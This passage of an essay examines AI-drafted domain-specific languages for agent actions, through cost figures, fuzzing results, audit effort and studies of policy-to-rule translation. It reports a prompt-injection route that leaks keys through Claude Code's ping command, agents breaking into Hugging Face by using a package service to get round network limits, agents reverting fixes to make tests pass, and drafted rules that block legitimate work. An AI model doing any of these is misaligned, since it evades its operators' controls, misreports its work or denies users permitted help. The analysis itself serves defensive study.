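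This approach nearly failed on the Linux kernel. Because the kernel is one huge program, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel then failed, Claude's compiler had miscompiled at least one file in the selection, and recompiling some of them with GCC helped find which. With different selections, the agents could look for different bugs.

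This worked because a correct C compiler already existed. A shop that invents a refund language has no second implementation it knows is correct. It could ask another model to write one, but somebody would have to decide which was correct when the two disagreed.

### What the tests had missed

Carlini lists the compiler's limitations himself. It can't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs frequently broke something that had worked.

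Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the compiler framework LLVM, read the code two weeks later. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and finds that remarkable. He recognised many ideas from LLVM in the design, which follows established practice, and saw nothing new in it. Some design choices seemed to him to aim at passing tests where a person would have looked for a general solution. According to gu-log's summary of his review, *Swift Creator Chris Lattner Reviews Claude's C Compiler* (2026), the parser recovers poorly from errors and the compiler doesn't really read system headers, the files that declare the functions an operating system offers.

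Lattner suspected that the compiler wouldn't do well beyond its test suite. John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group develops tools for fuzzing compilers, tested this. One of the tools, Csmith, generates random C programs for differential testing. Another, YARPGen, also computes in advance what each of its programs should print. Regehr (2026) recounts on his blog that in earlier results on GitHub, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. In each case it gave no warning, and the compiled program did the wrong thing.

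Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a failure, shrank the failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to use in repairing the compiler. After 11 such repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no further failures, and neither did about 200,000 programs from Csmith. Many of the 11 bugs involved confusing signed integers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones, which can't. Regehr thinks most of the bugs are the kind of mistake people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard carefully.

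Both sides can find support in this. The compiler had passed nearly all of its tests but still mistranslated about one in seven of the Csmith programs. Yet another model fixed each bug from a few lines of failing code, when Regehr had half expected the repairs to make things worse. He didn't try to understand the code, so he doesn't claim the repairs are good in any deeper sense. He is sure that more bugs remain in the parts of C that his tools don't cover.

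His two tools had already found many hundreds of bugs in other compilers, and anyone with a C compiler to test can use them. But they don't generate refund-desk programs, so a team with its own language has to build a generator for it first. Cedar's developers had to put considerable thought into theirs.

### Twenty cents a line

By Carlini's figures, the compiler cost 20,000 dollars for 100,000 lines, or about 20 cents a line. He says this is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself, and Regehr believes a lot of programmers couldn't produce such a capable compiler in six months.

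A later project cost about the same. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was written largely in a language called Zig until its developers had Claude rewrite it in Rust in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes 64 agents working through 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. The first attempts to run them in parallel failed because the agents kept undoing each other's work, which stopped once the developer told them which commands to avoid. Simon Willison (2026) reports on his blog that the rewrite added over a million lines and cost an estimated $165,000.

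| | C compiler | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | over 1 million |
| Cost of running the model | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Cost per line | about 20 cents | at most 17 cents |
| Tokens generated per line | about 1,400 | at most 690 |

The last row shows that the money went mainly to work other than writing the final code. A line of code is perhaps a dozen tokens long, so Carlini's agents generated around a hundred times as much text as ended up in the compiler. The rest must have been reasoning, commands, and code that they later replaced. They also read about 20,000 tokens for every line in the finished compiler.

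If the refund-desk language needed 1,000 lines, it would cost 200 dollars at Carlini's price. Confit SQL, a language from the software vendor Firetiger, has a parser of about 5,000 lines and a lexer (the part that splits text into words and symbols) of about 300. Together they would cost about 1,060 dollars. But there are good reasons not to rely on this price for a small language.

The estimate may well be too high. The agents spent much of their effort on a system so large that fixing one part broke another, which should never happen with a five-statement language. A tool such as ANTLR also generates most of a parser from the grammar, so the model has less to write.

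It may also be too low, because the C compiler and Bun both had something to copy. C has a published standard, test suites and GCC. Bun had its old code and, according to Willison, a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks on what a program does). For a new language, somebody first has to write the description and the tests. That work costs about the same whether the language has 1,000 lines or 100,000, so it adds much more to the cost per line of a small one.

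*CompCert4Lean* (2026) shows how much models can do when they start from a good original. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve the meaning of a program. The paper reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert to Lean in six weeks, and the new version has such a proof too. This is a much stronger guarantee than Carlini's compiler offers. But people had already worked out what a correct translation is and how to prove it, so the agents could start from that work.

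Lines of code are a doubtful unit. Carlini found that language models often write code that duplicates existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. If a model writes the refund language in 2,000 lines where 1,000 would do, the price per line is the same, but the code costs twice as much in total and the auditor has twice as much to read.

Even if the true price were five times higher, the refund-desk language would cost 1,000 dollars, which is less than a professional programmer earns in two weeks in many countries. For a language of this size, the cost of running the model is unlikely to determine whether the project is worthwhile. The work people have to do before and after the model writes its code matters more.

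### Who designs the language?

Unmesh Joshi, who built several small languages with the help of models, divides the work into two phases. In the first, a team designs the language and brainstorms with the model, which sketches alternatives, criticises a design or carries over an idea from another language. In the second, the model translates plain requests into the new language. Joshi insists in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* that people must stay in charge of the first phase, because they have to understand and own the design decisions.

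His main example is a language for testing distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. In one scenario, Bob saves a value through a server whose clock runs fast. Alice then saves a different value through another server. The system keeps the value with the latest timestamp, so a reader gets Bob's, and Alice's update is lost. This sequence is hard to follow in ordinary Java because it is mixed with instructions for starting servers and waiting for replies, whereas the program in Joshi's language reads almost like the description of an experiment.

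Joshi also designed the language so that a program compiles only if the programmer names the servers before writing a step and chooses a client before writing an action. He says that people arrive at such a structure by trying the language on real cases and changing whatever turns out to be awkward, not by writing a specification and letting a model generate the code, because a first specification is only a hypothesis.

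This makes the drafting loop look less complete. It begins with a description of the domain, and Joshi doubts that anyone can write an adequate one in advance. Programmers who write a validator by hand run into questions the description left open, such as what period the refund limit covers. Someone who reviews a finished validator may never ask them because, as Joshi observes, reviewing rarely forces people to struggle with a design the way writing does.

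The shop could have a model draft three versions of the refund language in an afternoon, try last month's complaints on each, and see where they differ. Few teams would have done that when each version took a programmer a week. Faster drafting could improve the design if the team uses the time it saves to try alternatives.

Lattner draws a similar conclusion from much larger systems, that as code becomes easy to produce, deciding what should exist becomes the scarce skill. *Workflow as Knowledge* (2026), a design for workflows that involve language models, takes Cabot's experiment as support for using models to propose parts of a DSL, which it calls candidates, but not for giving them authority over the language. These are all judgements from experience, and none of these writers compared a human-designed language with one that a model had designed alone.

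### Hours, failures and checks that nobody counted

Gallego Arias's single day is the only figure here for a person's working time on a new language. Gallego Arias knew Lean well and spent the day on a demonstration that nobody has to rely on. Carlini gives the model's cost to within a few hundred dollars but not the hours he spent on tests, which took most of his effort. If he had worked on the project for both weeks, the price per line would have to include his salary too. Klabnik doesn't say how long he spent reviewing Rue.

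The reports also leave out most of the failures. Klabnik mentions his abandoned first attempt but not what it cost. Carlini had used the same C compiler project to test earlier Claude models, most of which could barely produce a working compiler. The 20,000 dollars cover only the run with Opus 4.6. People whose language never worked have little reason to write about it. The successes therefore show what a skilled user can do with a capable model, but a shop can't use them to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

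The prices also exclude the cost of assurance. Regehr's fuzzing and the 11 repairs came after Carlini published his total, and they used tools that had existed for years. Carlini worries that programmers may deploy software they have never personally verified. He writes that when tests pass, it is easy to assume the job is done, though it rarely is.

Cabot suggests comparing the quality of model-drafted DSLs with that of DSLs people wrote. To compare cost as well, researchers would have to record everyone's hours, from the first conversation about the domain to the last repair, and include failed projects. Both groups would have to keep counting hours until their DSLs met the same standard. For an action language, checking this could involve independent testers spending a week trying to get a forbidden program past the validator.

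## Does the drafted language allow and forbid the right things?

The drafted language may let a forbidden program past the validator, or it may reject programs that the shop wants to allow. A tester who only looks for ways to break in is unlikely to notice the second fault. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, sets a strict standard that covers both faults. It requires the written policy and the formal rules to allow and forbid the same requests in every situation the system can reach. No program can check this directly, because the policy is written in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

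According to the same paper, developers typically have a model translate the policy into rules and don't validate the result. Software that enforces those rules perfectly will also enforce any mistakes the model made in translation.

### Where the faults sit

A drafted language can go wrong in its grammar, its rules or its primitives, or in the way its components fit together. These are examples from the refund desk:

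| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The grammar admits too much | LIST accepts any list in the shop's database, including "all_orders" | The agent can send an apology to every customer the shop has ever had |
| The validator and the interpreter read a program differently | "refund 1.500" means 1.50 euros to the validator and 1,500 euros to the interpreter | A payment of 1,500 euros passes the 200-euro limit |
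| A primitive does more than its name suggests | "find order" also marks the complaint as settled | Complaints disappear before anyone has dealt with them |
| A rule is missing | Nothing stops a second refund for the same order | A customer gets the money twice |
| A rule blocks legitimate work | The validator demands approval for every loop | The agent can't send five apologies by itself |

A grammar that admits too much is hard to notice in everyday use, because every legitimate program still works. *HyGenar* (2025), which describes a way for models to infer grammars from examples, calls this over-generalisation. The paper reports finding no standard measure for it and introduces one. The measure counts the rules a grammar needs to parse the valid examples, and flags possible over-generalisation if the drafted grammar needs more than one and a half times as many as a correct one. But it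 would miss "all_orders", since none of the valid examples would use it.

If the parser passes the amount on as text, the validator and the interpreter can convert it to different numbers. A point separates euros from cents in some countries and thousands in others. Either reading is sensible, so each component could pass its own tests. The fault disappears if the parser converts the amount once and both components use the result.

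Primitives have caused security problems in real systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed human approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but could run "ping" without approval. Ping checks whether another computer responds, and it first looks up that computer's name over the internet. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and put them in the name, so that the lookup would send the keys to the attacker's server.

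Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had access to a service for fetching software packages. This service could also send other requests to the internet, and the agents used it to get around the limits on their network access.

A primitive can be too broad even without an attacker. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, imagine a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. Its user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but it also emails the colleague to explain why, which reveals the treatment. A list of permitted tools can't prevent this, because the agent used only permitted tools for their intended purposes. Doshi and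 colleagues therefore propose a rule about the information itself, under which no email may contain details that are private to someone other than its recipient.

Human designers can make all of these mistakes too. But a model may draft a primitive with very little information about the system behind it, and the name of a function in the shop's software doesn't describe everything the function does.

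### How 300 euros get past a 200-euro limit

Suppose the manager's description of the refund desk says: "Refunds of more than 200 euros need approval." She means the total for a run. A model could just as reasonably apply the limit to each refund, and draft a validator that works like this:

```
for each refund statement in the program:
    if its amount is more than 200:
        reject the program
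accept the program
```

The agent then submits a program for five late parcels:

```
for each order in late_parcels do
  refund 60.00
  message apology
end
```

The validator finds one refund statement, compares 60 with 200 and accepts the program. The interpreter runs the loop five times, and each time the refund primitive sends 60 euros. The shop pays out 300 euros without approval, although the parser, the interpreter and the primitive all worked correctly.

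Adding up the amounts in the text wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the number 60 appears there only once. The validator has to calculate the total from the structure of the program:

```
total(refund A)                      = A
total(for each order in L do P end)  = length(L) × total(P)
total(S1 S2 ... Sn)                  = total(S1) + total(S2) + ... + total(Sn)
total(any other statement)           = 0
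```

The checker should accept a program only if the total is at most 200 euros. Here the total is 5 × 60 = 300 euros, so it rejects the program. The same rules also cover nested loops. If two nested loops each run over five orders, a 10-euro refund in the inner loop adds up to 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 euros.

The model that drafted the faulty validator will probably write tests for it too. If it still believes that the limit applies to each refund, it might write these:

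| Test program | Result the test expects | Result the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of 150 euros | Accept | Accept |
| One refund of 250 euros | Reject | Reject |
| A loop with five refunds of 60 euros | Accept | Reject |

All three tests pass. Together they run every line of the validator, so a code coverage tool would report 100 percent. It can't detect that the code for adding up refunds is missing. If a programmer later corrects the validator, the third test will fail, and a coding agent told to make all tests pass might put the fault back.

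*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes the same problem. A test that expects the wrong result can pass on the faulty code and cover it, so anyone who judges tests by passing and coverage will rate it highly. The paper also cites an earlier study of short functions, where tests that models wrote from faulty code inherited its faults and fault detection fell from 25 percent to about 14 percent.

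The loop in the third test is a good program to test, and only the expected result is wrong. This seems to be typical. For *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from descriptions of programming tasks and examined the incorrect ones by hand. On six of the seven sets of tasks, 80 to 91 percent of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had an unsuitable input.

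Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests may help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote checks for ten real bugs from written requirements alone, and their checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. But the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty code with the corrected version, so it described exactly the behaviour that had gone wrong. The shop's manager has no corrected version. If she had written "at most 200 euros in total per run", tests based on her description would probably catch the fault. But a second model could misread the sentence she did write in the same way as the first.

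*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that tests caught more faults in model-written code when their expected results came from a written specification, but that people still had to check those results.

Checking one action at a time let large sums through in a simulation. *NOMOS*, the system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, had three rules for a simulated bank, covering who receives a payment, where a password comes from and whether the user asked for a change. None added up amounts. In one attack, hidden text told the agent to send money in instalments of 10,000 dollars. The rules blocked payments to the attacker's account. But in one run the agent sent four instalments to someone the customer had paid before, and all 40,000 dollars went through, although the customer had only asked a question. The bank's rules contained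 no limit on totals, so the model hadn't misread one.

### How accurately do models turn intentions into rules?

TLA+ is a language for describing how a system may behave, precisely enough for software to examine every state a small version of the system can reach. Amazon has used it since 2011 to verify storage and database services. In some ways it is ideal for testing whether AI models can write specifications, because one tool checks a specification's form and another examines the behaviour it describes.

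*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 LLMs on 26 existing specifications. The LLMs received the explanatory comments, and in some conditions part of the specification, and had to write the rest. A parser checked the syntax, and a model checker, which explores a specification's states, then examined the specifications that parsed.

With the type of prompt that worked best for syntax, the 25 open-weight models wrote valid syntax in 26.6 percent of attempts. Another type, which led the model through the parts of a specification, had the highest pass rate on the model checker, at 8.6 percent. In a separate test of five proprietary models, GPT-5 wrote valid syntax for all 26 specifications, but only 7 passed the model checker.

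The models were probably better than these figures suggest. With three of the four types of prompt, no open-weight model passed the model checker even once, mostly because of technical problems such as missing modules that kept the checker from loading the specification. Bisharat and colleagues tested GPT-5 with one of these three types, so some of its 19 failures may have the same cause. The comments may also have left out information the model needed. A refund validator could be written in Python, which models handle far better than TLA+, whose public collection contains only a few hundred modules. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

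In another respect, the figures may be too generous, because a specification can pass the model checker and still describe the wrong system. One of its conditions may be too weak, for example. If a specification of the refund desk required only that no single refund exceed 200 euros, the faulty validator would satisfy it.

*NOMOS* is a closer comparison, because its rules restrict what an agent may do. In that study, gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model, read the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop five times each. It proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, including many duplicates. Software then checked each rule against the descriptions of the agent's tools and found structural defects in 36.7 percent of the airline rules and 13.2 percent of the shop rules. One rule, for instance, required the customer's confirmation before the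 agent could look up a flight's status. Others depended on information that the relevant tool didn't accept.

The developers also tried a separate set of drafted rules without these checks. Eight of the airline's 14 rules and three of the shop's five would not have worked. A larger frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 proposed rules depended on information that the tool didn't accept, and another would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

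A rule can pass the structural checks and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests when the bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. When the developers applied the rule to recorded conversations that had ended successfully, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

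Missing rules were harder to measure. The developers compared the agent's actions with rules that people had written independently. By that standard, 6.9 percent of the agent's changes in the simulated shop broke the policy, compared with 30.8 percent without the checks. More than half of the remaining violations involved two policy clauses that the model's rules didn't cover. One governs where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

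The measured error rate was at first only 3.3 percent, because the hand-written rules didn't cover these clauses properly either. The developers found the gap when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a second opinion on 160 of the agent's actions and looked into the disagreements. The measured rate then doubled, although the model's rules hadn't changed.

The comparison also failed to catch allowed actions that the rules refused. On recorded airline conversations, the model's rules refused 228 actions, and the hand-written reference rules refused all of them too. But at least four of these refusals were wrong, because the policy lets customers with basic-economy tickets change to a better cabin on the same flights. Both sets of rules were based on too strict a reading of the policy, so their agreement did not show that either was correct.

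Legitimate work also suffered in a test of a stronger model. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 drafted rules for an agent's tool calls from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and records of attacks. GPT-5.5 revised the rules over ten rounds, a solver looked for violations of predefined safety requirements, and people reviewed the result. The team then tested the rules on attacks not used in drafting them.

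With the rules in place, at most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded against any of the four agent models on AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing, open-ended tasks. Without them, between 3.6 and 11.1 percent succeeded. But the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed fell from 76.7 to 60 percent with the rules, while the share for one of the other agents did not fall. Rules that GPT-5.5 had drafted for a different benchmark stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10 percent of the ordinary tasks under them.

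Zhang and colleagues also had three models draft rules automatically, with less training material, fewer rounds and no human review. Attack success stayed below 1 percent with all three sets of rules, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 28.3 to 53.3 percent. Measuring only attack success would have missed this difference.

The benchmarks' own software checked whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether the attacker had succeeded. This is a sensible way to measure practical effects, but it doesn't measure how many rules are correct. If a rule allows a dangerous action that none of the attacks tries, the score doesn't change.

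For an in-car assistant, it is even harder to tell how good the drafted rules are. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system in which a model translates the manufacturer's policy into rules that software can apply. For example, when the air conditioning goes on, the policy requires the car to close every window that is more than 20 percent open. The resulting rule gets the window positions, compares each with 20 and determines which commands are still missing. If the driver's window is 25 percent open, the passenger's fully open and the rear windows at 0 and 10 percent, the agent must close the two front windows.

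The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had three attempts at each of 30 tasks that its developers hadn't seen. It succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks (53.3 percent), compared with 15 (50 percent) for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded at least once on 80 percent of tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for the baseline. But these results measure the whole assistant, which also had 25 other software checks and a second model as a critic, so they don't show how many sentences of the policy the model translated correctly.

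The software guards against some bad translations by enforcing a rule only if it can confirm that the rule's command is valid. Otherwise, it treats the rule as advice. This prevents impossible commands, but it also leaves the policy's requirement unenforced. Bouchekir and colleagues note that the checks flag nothing when no rule covers a task.

### How often is AI-written code faulty?

A model that interprets the policy correctly can still write a buggy parser. *SAFuzz* (2026), which describes a system for fuzzing AI-written code, reports how often a coding agent's solutions to programming problems were buggy. The rate was 29 percent with the original wording, 27 percent when the wording drew attention to very large numbers (a common cause of errors), and 35 percent when the agent had to rely mainly on examples. A vague description may therefore lead to worse code, though the differences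 are small.

Programming problems differ from parsers and validators, and we still lack fault rates for drafted action languages. The refund desk's grammar is tiny and models have been trained on many parsers, so 29 percent may be much too high an estimate for its parser. But the C compiler Claude wrote still mistranslated some programs after passing nearly all of its tests.

Even if each component of the trusted code has a low fault rate, the language as a whole can also have a higher one. If the parser, validator, interpreter and primitives each had an independent 29 percent chance of containing a bug, about three in four drafts would have at least one. The real figure could be far lower after a few rounds of testing and repair, and many bugs wouldn't let a forbidden program through.

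### Every later program inherits the fault

When an agent writes a faulty program, the damage is usually limited to that run. The telescope program that didn't save its exposures, for example, would have wasted one night. A fault in the language also affects future programs written in it.

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 programs the refund agent writes each month would exceed the limit. A correct validator would stop all 20, but the faulty one would let through any that split the money into refunds of 200 euros or less, which could be all 20, every month. The loss can also grow without a new program, because the loop that paid 300 euros for five late parcels would pay 4,800 euros if a snowstorm delayed 80.

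An attacker can exploit this consistency, because a gap in a validator is there on every attempt, while a trick that persuades a model to misbehave may work only some of the time. Someone who discovers that the refund desk never adds up its payments can keep using the same kind of program until a person intervenes.

Overly strict rules spread in the same way. In the *NOMOS* experiments, the shop's policy required the agent to verify a customer's identity at the start of a conversation. The model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was verified, including the two tools the agent needed for verification. If enforced as written, the rule would have prevented the agent from helping any customer. A fault like this would be noticed on the first day, but the missing sum at the refund desk might not be, because customers who receive money have no reason to complain.

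Correcting the validator once likewise protects every program that runs afterwards. But a correction can also cause new problems. In another *NOMOS* test, on a simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat service, one drafted rule checked a field that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks got through. The developers' software replaced the rule with a broader condition that stopped all 15, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed then fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

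Fixing the shop's validator also doesn't undo the effects of programs it has already accepted. Someone still has to go through those programs and add up their refunds.

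## Who can audit the language, and how much work is that?

An audit before launch should find a missing limit before the shop loses money. At the refund desk, the manager knows that the 200-euro limit covers the whole run, and a programmer can see that the validator never computes a total. Unless they talk, neither may notice the problem. A complete audit also includes questions that neither can answer.

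### Four people at the refund desk

| What someone has to judge | A question at the refund desk | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | May the agent refund postage if only one of three items arrived broken? | Domain expert |
| The grammar and the meaning of programs | Does "refund 45.00" in a loop pay 45 euros for each order, or 45 euros shared among them? | Language engineer |
| The trusted code, including the primitives | Which account does the refund primitive pay into, and who can change it? | Security reviewer |
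| The decision to deploy | Do the hours that the agent saves justify the remaining risk? | Accountable owner |

The manager is the domain expert here, and the accountable owner might be the shop's director, who has to answer for any losses.

Suppose the manager's rule is that a refund goes back to the customer who paid. The language engineer finds no field for a bank account in the grammar, so the agent can't choose where the money goes. The manager and the engineer would each approve their part. The security reviewer then opens the refund primitive and sees that it pays into the bank account in the customer's profile, which customers can edit on the website. A thief with a stolen password could enter his own bank details, report a broken cup and collect the refund. The manager has to decide whether refunds may go only to the original card, and what to do when that card has expired. The director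 has to decide whether the agent can start work before someone changes the primitive.

An audit requires knowledge of the domain, language development and security, and one person seldom has all three. Mernik and colleagues considered it rare for someone to have even the first two. Someone with all three still shouldn't decide alone whether to deploy a language they built, because they want it to launch and will probably read its rules the same way they did the first time.

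The manager doesn't have to learn to read code, though. The language engineer can show her the loop that pays 60 euros for each of five late parcels and ask whether the shop would allow it without approval. If she says no, they have found the fault in a minute, but only because the engineer thought to show her that loop.

Cabot sketches several ways to divide the work of building a language. When little is at stake, he thinks a domain expert could build the whole language with a model's help. In other cases, a language engineer leads and delegates some of the work to the model. Cabot doesn't discuss a security reviewer or an accountable owner. Those roles were less necessary in his own example, the funding language, which only describes how a project handles sponsorship money. Because a refund language triggers actual payments, the manager and a model shouldn't build it by themselves.

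### How long does the reading take?

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. How fast the developers read affected how many defects they found, even after the analysis allowed for differences in ability. A rate of 200 lines an hour or less was effective.

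AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives a somewhat higher upper limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour, based on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The company that sold Cisco its reviewing software analysed the data, so it had an interest in showing that quick reviews work.

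Reading the 5,300 lines of Confit SQL's parser and lexer at 200 to 400 lines an hour would take 13 to 27 hours. Concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes, according to AgileConnection, so the reading should be split into shorter sittings. At two one-hour sittings a day, it would take 7 to 14 working days.

A formal inspection, in which several people prepare alone and then go through the code together, takes much longer. The University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate* estimates that inspecting 500 statements can take 40 person-hours. The table applies these rates to two languages, using Carlini's 20 cents a line for drafting and assuming 80 dollars an hour for a reviewer's time.

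| | Refund desk, 1,000 lines | Confit SQL's parser and lexer, 5,300 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting by a model | $200 | $1,060 |
| One careful reader | 2.5 to 5 hours, $200 to $400 | 13 to 27 hours, $1,060 to $2,120 |
| Formal inspection | up to 80 person-hours, $6,400 | up to 424 person-hours, about $34,000 |

The inspection figures overstate the work because they include blank lines and lines with only a bracket as statements. Even so, a single reader costs about as much as the model or twice as much, and a formal inspection could cost 32 times as much as the model. Drafting will probably become cheaper as models improve, but readers' hourly rates won't fall with it.

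One careful reading of the refund desk's language takes an afternoon, which is too little work to rule the language out, but even a careful reader misses a lot. In Kemerer and Paulk's data, developers reviewing their own code at the recommended speed found only a little more than half of the defects. If the draft of the refund language had 20 faults, as many as nine could remain. Someone reviewing a model's code doesn't have an author's blind spots, but also lacks an author's knowledge of what each part is meant to do.

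The same developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects when they reviewed designs. This is encouraging for a small language, because its grammar is a large part of its design, and the refund desk's grammar has only eight lines. The four people could review it together before the model writes any code.

A missing rule is especially hard to find by reading the code. Each line of the faulty validator does something sensible, so readers have to notice that no line adds up the refunds. They can do this if they have a list of rules and look for the code that enforces each one, but if they start with the code, they may agree with every line and not notice that a rule is missing.

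Reading speed also depends on what the reader already knows. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, for example, the developer of a set of tools for SQLite, a widely used database, describes spending most of January 2026 letting Claude do almost all of the design and programming. When he finally reviewed the result in detail, he didn't understand large parts of it. It had more than 500 tests, but he had repeatedly thought of a new test case and realised that the design of some component was completely wrong. He threw the code away and started again.

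In the second version he made the design decisions himself and reviewed every change. He could check the model's work on a grammar rule within a minute or two, because he knew exactly what each rule should produce. SQLite has more than 400 grammar rules, so checking them all at that speed would take 7 to 13 hours.

The project took about 250 hours of his time over three months, and his Claude subscription cost 200 pounds a month. If he paid for all three months, the model cost him less than 2.50 pounds per hour of his work. He doesn't say how many of those hours he spent reviewing.

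### What happens when code arrives faster than people can read it?

Some people have stopped reading the code that AI generates for them. *I built a programming language using Claude Code* describes four weeks spent on a language without looking at any of its code. PostHog's *I wrote a 70x faster SQL parser while barely looking at the code* covers 16,000 lines of parser code that would have taken 40 to 80 hours to read. Klabnik reviewed the changes to Rue, but at the pace the figures in The Stack suggest, reading every line would have taken him 12 to 24 hours a day.

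This may be reasonable in their situations. Nobody relies on the cat's language to protect their money, and PostHog had an older parser whose results the new one had to match. A new action language has no older version to check it against, and its purpose is to stop the agent from doing things it shouldn't.

The best evidence of what happens inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed with the help of AI within a year.

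To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among the developer's coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays or the target itself. Because developers chose when to start, the method can't fully separate AI's effect from other changes that began at the same time.

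The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI under their stricter assumptions. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewing didn't keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
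| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without commenting. The reviewers may have had no more attention to give. Human review became thinner across the company, not just for the AI's work. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with an AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20 percent longer from the first review to completion.

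The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, and so did the share of proposed changes that they accepted. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they can't rule out faults that take longer to appear or that these measures don't capture. This limitation matters for an action language because developers undo a change when somebody notices a problem, and nobody may notice an overpaid refund.

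The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited budgets for coding tools and many new projects. It had less reason than most companies to worry about the cost of generating code, which may have increased the pressure on reviewers.

The evidence from open-source projects is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and this share hardly changed after coding agents arrived. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. But the gap disappeared when contributors were weighted appropriately, which suggests that a few very active people caused it.

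*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, developers usually closed it without any explicit review. These pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people who didn't own the code than when they came from core members. One might expect the opposite, since an outsider is more likely to misunderstand the code.

Even if a company reviews everything, faster coding may not lead to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

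Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines code from the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This figure measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human work, just as a second lorry is without a second driver. If the two inputs count equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for a single stage:

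```
output = (0.5 × code^-3 + 0.5 × human work^-3)^(-1/3)
```

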